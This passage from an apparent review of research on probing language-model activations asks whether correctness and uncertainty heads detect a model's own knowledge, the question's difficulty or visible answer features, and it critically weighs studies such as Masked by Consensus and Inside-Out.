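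Combining the scores gave mixed results, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. Adding the correctness head improved the AUROC of a semantic entropy head in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. It improved the AUROC of semantic entropy from ten samples in only 5 of 12. For Llama-3.2-3B on trivia, it lowered AUROC from 0.884 to 0.863. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The combination is most useful when repeated sampling takes too much compute or when a model often gives the same wrong answer.

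### A larger model's confidence as the target

A language model can be unsure because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the text could continue in several ways, and neither correctness nor semantic entropy shows which. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model to tell the two causes apart. In the paper's example, about a Swedish lake, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. If a small model is unsure after both prompts and a larger one is unsure only after the second, the small model's uncertainty after the first is probably epistemic.

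The experimenters ran both models on the same text and labelled each token by the entropy of the larger model's prediction. They then trained a head on the small model's activations to predict the label. At test time, the head needs only the small model.

A head could do well at this task without learning anything about knowledge, just by copying the small model's entropy, because the two models tend to be unsure about the same tokens. To rule this out, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate heads on narrow bands of that entropy. Suppose the small model gives four continuations equal probability after each of the two phrases about Vänern. Its entropy is 2 bits both times, so copying it wouldn't distinguish the phrases. Within the band from 2 to 3 bits, the head had to separate tokens where the larger model's entropy was close to 0 from those where it was also between 2 and 3 bits. The researchers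 also balanced the two classes and matched the preceding tokens, so that a head couldn't rely on cues such as a full stop.

The table gives the AUROC of linear heads trained on Wikipedia articles and tested on four kinds of text.

| Small and larger model | Wikipedia | Code | Stack Exchange | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
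| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

For the first pair, the best threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54 on Wikipedia, so the bands had removed nearly all of the easy signal. The paper's summary reports scores above 0.8 for transfer to code, but only one of the three pairs reached that level. The task was also easier than what a real system would face, because the tests left out tokens where the larger model's entropy was between the two groups. With those tokens included, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to 75%.

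Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method without a trained head. They put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt as a hint and measured how strongly the model then repeated it, expecting more repetition where the model lacked knowledge. For LLaMA 7B, the strength of repetition predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, but for the Pythia models the predictions were close to chance.

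The larger model is an imperfect stand-in for the truth, which weakens the target. If the larger model also lacks a fact, the small model's ignorance is mislabelled as randomness in the text. If the larger model has memorised a passage, even an arbitrary choice of words looks like something the small model could have known. To limit this, Ahdritz and colleagues used Wikipedia articles written after the LLaMA models' training data ended. The label also depends only on the larger model's confidence, so a confident mistake counts as knowledge.

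Using a better model as the larger one would reduce some of these errors, but that model might also memorise more text. The researchers tried to replace the larger model with questions whose type of uncertainty was known in advance. For example, a question about who wrote a book has one right answer, while a request for a book by a given author usually has several. They could not produce a varied enough set of such questions, and the models often did not respond to them as expected.

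## Whether a correctness head reads the model or the question

Researchers often treat a working correctness head as evidence that a language model represents its own uncertainty. They reason that if a head can predict errors from the model's activations, those activations must contain information about the errors.

A head can predict correctness without reading the model's own uncertainty, because the activations also encode the question. Suppose a model answers 90% of physics questions and 30% of local history questions correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A head that recognises only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.81, although it couldn't separate the physics questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

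There are three rival explanations for a head's success:

- The question is visibly hard, so any capable reader could predict the error.
- The text of the answer gives the error away, for example because it breaks off halfway.
- The model's output probabilities already carry the signal.

If the question or the answer text explains the head's accuracy, the head doesn't need this model's activations. If the output probabilities explain it, the model does represent its uncertainty, but that uncertainty can be read from the probabilities without a head.

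### Predicting errors from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a head to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from only an embedding of the question. The embedding came from a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. They compared this head with a multilayer head trained on Llama's activations from before it answered.

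They also repeated the test with fewer shortcuts. On some datasets they removed questions with two possible answers, because a guess on those is right half the time. On others they trained and tested the heads on different subjects, and on Mintaka they did both. The table gives each head's AUROC.

| Dataset | Question encoder | Llama's activations | Question encoder, fewer shortcuts | Llama's activations, fewer shortcuts |
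|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original ParaRel, a head with no access to Llama's internal state scores within 6 points of one that reads it. With fewer shortcuts, both heads do worse, but the lead of the head that reads Llama's state grows to 13 points. Its lead also grows on HotpotQA, from 10 points to 18, but barely changes on Mintaka. On Explain, whose questions need long answers, the lead falls from 15 points to 7.

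Seo and colleagues treat the lead as the part of the score that comes from the model's self-awareness. This is only a rough estimate, because an 8-billion-parameter model may simply understand the question better than a small encoder does. For example, it may recognise that a name belongs to an obscure footballer, which another large model might also recognise.

Dates can also be a shortcut. If a test mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended, a head can do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds obscure questions about older facts, which the model often gets wrong. It counts a head's performance as evidence of internal information only to the extent that the head beats a classifier given features such as the question's year, subject,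 length and keywords.

### Predicting one model's errors with another model

A stricter control is a second language model of about the same size. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's errors on exam questions from MMLU. When the predictors were given the answer being judged, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. When they were given only the question, neither model predicted its own errors better than the other did. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

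These two figures are weak evidence, however. Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do equally well.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own errors, then trained another copy on the graded answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B. The second copy predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835, so much of the skill of predicting errors carries over between models. But the second copy also had eight times as many graded answers, so the result doesn't show that a model's own activations add nothing. Fine-tuning also changes those activations, so a test of what a frozen model represents has to use heads instead.

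### *Masked by Consensus*

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on frozen Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained linear heads to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. One head read the model's own activations at the last token of the question. The others read the activations of the other two models, or of an embedding model, for the same question. They repeated this at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over layers.

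On the ordinary test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's in predicting whether it would answer correctly. On factual questions, only Gemma's own head beat the best head from another model. Gemma's activations were also the best outside source for predicting the other two models in most cases, so they are probably more informative in general rather than specially informative about Gemma.

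Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose Llama's activations show perfectly whether Llama will be right but contain nothing about Qwen. If the two models agree on 80% of questions, a head on Llama's activations can still predict Qwen's result correctly on all of those, though it would be wrong on all the others.

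They therefore retested the heads only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the AUROC of each model's own head minus that of the best head from another model. The results come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a possible source.

| Dataset | Test questions | Gemma | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | All | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 |
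| Mintaka | Disagreements | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | All | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 |
| TriviaQA | Disagreements | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| HotpotQA | All | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| HotpotQA | Disagreements | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| MATH | Disagreements | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |

On factual disagreements, heads on a model's own activations did better than other models' heads in all nine comparisons. All nine differences were statistically significant in the main experiment, and seven remained significant after Qwen3-32B was added. A model's own activations gave no advantage on mathematics. On GSM1K, other models' heads did better at most layers, though that dataset has only about 140 to 220 disagreements for each pair of models.

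The researchers trained the heads on all the training questions and selected disagreements only for testing. Training on disagreements alone would have spoiled the test, because Qwen is right on those questions exactly when Llama is wrong. A head on Llama's activations could have learned to predict Qwen's correctness perfectly by reversing Llama's own signal, without any information about Qwen.

### How large the advantage is

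The paper reports an advantage of about 5% on factual questions. This is a share of the distance between the other model's head and a perfect score, not a 5-point difference in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the distance is 0.034/0.068, or 0.5. The other model's head therefore scores about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same calculation, the models' own heads score between about 0.50 and 0.57 across all nine factual comparisons, which is little better than guessing. At the best layer, the leads are 0.03 to 0.08, but the models' own heads reach only about 0.53 to 0.59.

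Part of the lead may also come from selecting questions on which the two models disagree. Since one model is right and the other wrong on each of these questions, anything the head on the other model has learned about that model's own success pushes its predictions in the wrong direction. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions can't explain the lead because difficulty should affect both heads equally, but this handicap affects only the head on the other model. Still, the handicap arises mainly if a model's activations contain information specific to its own success. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some privileged knowledge exists, but weaker evidence of how much.

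The lead is close to zero in the early layers and becomes reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the heads detect whether the model has retrieved a fact. Models memorise different facts, so another model's activations can't fully reveal whether retrieval succeeded. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, which every model receives as input.

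Even on factual questions, the heads mostly use the topic. Heads trained on activations from only a list of each question's names and nouns kept 54% of the original heads' above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. On GSM1K, whose problems depend on how the quantities relate, they did no better than guessing.

### Two answers to the same question

Another way to rule out question difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question. The head read the activations over the first 48 tokens of each answer,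 and Kirin left out answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

On the first set of 599 questions, the head predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Neither figure accounts for question difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin used a baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about the question, such as proof length and the number of rules. This baseline scored 0.681 and the head 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, but the 95% interval for that increase runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the head may have added nothing.

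In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, the head scored the right answer above the wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The question's difficulty can't explain this. However, a classifier that only counted the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The signal was in the visible text, so the result doesn't show that the activations contain anything more.

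Both methods may have detected how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs of right and wrong answers, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier. The head picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. It also did little better than chance on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems (53%) and on pairs from another version of the model (57%).

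### What a finished answer gives away

A finished answer can reveal even more than its opening words. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked small language models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. It compared heads on the models' activations with a classifier given ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

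For a model with 4 billion parameters, the ten features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the head. Adding the head to the features did not improve the prediction. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which is obvious from reading the answer. On new kinds of argument, four features related to the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every head that read the activations before the answer.

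The labels were another source of error. Labels based on keywords partly depended on how long and complete the answers were, so a head could predict them by detecting those features. When two large language models judged the answers instead, the share marked correct under the strict standard fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains heads on the activations of an "observer" model that reads what a different model has written. One head detected false content with an AUROC of 0.894, and 0.881 among responses of similar length. A head can therefore detect errors in a finished text without the writing model's activations, though the study doesn't test whether those would have worked better.

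### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues restricted the answer to one word so that its wording could not reveal errors. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single change, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered yes every time, so it was right exactly half the time.

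A linear head on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments came in 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure left out of training. This looks like clear evidence that the model contains more information about validity than its answers show.

But the model's own output already contained most of the signal. The model computes a logit for "yes" and one for "no", and answers yes when the margin, the yes logit minus the no logit, is positive. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The model answers yes to all four, even though both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones. A threshold of 4.5 instead of 0 would make every answer right.

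Qwen3-0.6B's margins ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A single new threshold, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin to about zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while leaving the ranking largely unchanged.

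### Wrong threshold, hidden verdict or no verdict

Comparing the margin with a head gives three possible diagnoses when a model's answers are no better than guessing.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the head | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Hidden verdict | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| No verdict | Low | Low | Nothing that a linear head can provide |

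Qwen3-0.6B mainly has the wrong threshold. The hidden part is the head's lead of 0.076 over the margin, which shrinks in larger models. The table gives the accuracy of the models' ordinary written answers.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

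Qwen3-8B was less accurate than Qwen3-4B mostly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Qwen3-4B did contain some information that was missing from its answers. The head was right 63% of the time on the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B got wrong.

A second task gave a clear case of "no verdict", which shows that the test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. The model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether a final position was correct. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the head 0.58. With two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the margin scored 0.59 and the head 0.70.

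The three diagnoses don't cover every failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "A" or "B" instead of yes or no, its margin under one ordering of the options had an AUROC of 0.03. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, so changing the threshold could not have fixed the model's answers.

### Another model's activations for the same conclusions

A model that always answers yes is right exactly when the conclusion is valid. A head that detects valid conclusions therefore predicts this model's errors, even without information about the model's state. A head on the activations of Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from a different family, reached 0.990 on the same conclusions, compared with 0.964 for Qwen3-0.6B's own head.

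The paper describes the Phi head as trained on Qwen3-0.6B and then applied to Phi. The two models' activation vectors have different lengths, so the researchers probably trained a new head on Phi's activations for the same arguments. In either case, the information isn't unique to Qwen3-0.6B.

Part of the signal comes from the conclusion alone. When the researchers removed the premises, a head on Qwen3-0.6B's activations still had an AUROC of 0.817, because many invalid conclusions are implausible by themselves. When the invalid conclusions were made by swapping who did what to whom, the AUROC was only 0.592 without the premises but 0.915 with them, so the model does use the premises to some extent.

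### The case for hidden knowledge

Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model's activations can encode the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in a more controlled way in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from a head on the activations or from the model's outputs.

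One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine with the same number. The researchers scored two right answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Scoring answers by the probability that Gemma-2-9B would write them put the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and using the probability of "true" as the score, did so in five. A linear head on the model's activations did so in all eight.

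The full study used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as the author of a book or the spouse of a person. Each of three models generated 1,000 answers per question. For every model and kind of fact, the head ranked answers better than every output-based score. Its average relative lead over the best of those scores was 40%, with 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. On about 7% of questions, the head ranked a right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never generated a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

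Question difficulty can't explain the result, because every comparison is between answers to the same question. A wrong threshold can't explain it either, because moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. But the head was trained on labelled examples and the output-based scores were not, which may account for some of the head's lead.

The main experiment also doesn't train a head on another model's activations. A head on a second model that encodes who makes the B58 might rank the answers just as well. Gekhman and colleagues therefore give strong evidence that activations contain knowledge missing from a model's answers, but not that this knowledge is found only in that model. Using the head to pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers brought a small practical gain, raising average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

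### The case that heads detect recall rather than truth

The sceptics' evidence concerns errors that a head can't detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data often mentions "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together. The model may correctly write that Obama studied in Chicago, or wrongly write that he was born there. Both sentences come from the same learned association, whereas no such association exists when the model invents a birthplace for someone who wasn't in its training data.

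To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its predicted answer changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. They then trained heads to distinguish each kind of error from right answers. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Input | Errors without an association | Errors with an association |
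|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The head was good at detecting errors about subjects the model barely knew and much worse at detecting mistaken associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Some of the overlap between mistaken associations and right answers comes from the method, which selected these errors because they depend on the subject as strongly as right answers do. But altering the activations at the subject's name also affected both in similar ways, which is a separate sign that the model produces them by the same process.

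This is evidence that the head does not detect truth, but it could still have privileged knowledge, because whether a model is recalling something is a fact about that model. The finding also fits the results of Ashuach and colleagues, whose heads had an advantage on facts but not on mathematics. Both studies suggest that a correctness head on factual questions partly detects whether this model has stored something about the subject. Much of that can still be predicted from outside the model, since the subject's popularity alone reached 0.87.

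### Whether the model uses the signal

The same dispute exists about what models can report in words. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that an observer could predict a model's behaviour better with the model's own explanations of its answers than with another model's explanations of the same answers. The studies tested different abilities, so both results could be right.

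Even privileged knowledge in a model's activations does not necessarily affect what the model does. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a head to predict from a model's activations whether its attempt at a mathematics problem would succeed. They used the head's score to decide when the model should stop, ask a question and rewrite the current step using the reply. The reply usually came from another copy of the same model, so it added no outside knowledge. These interruptions were as likely to ruin a correct attempt as to fix a wrong one.
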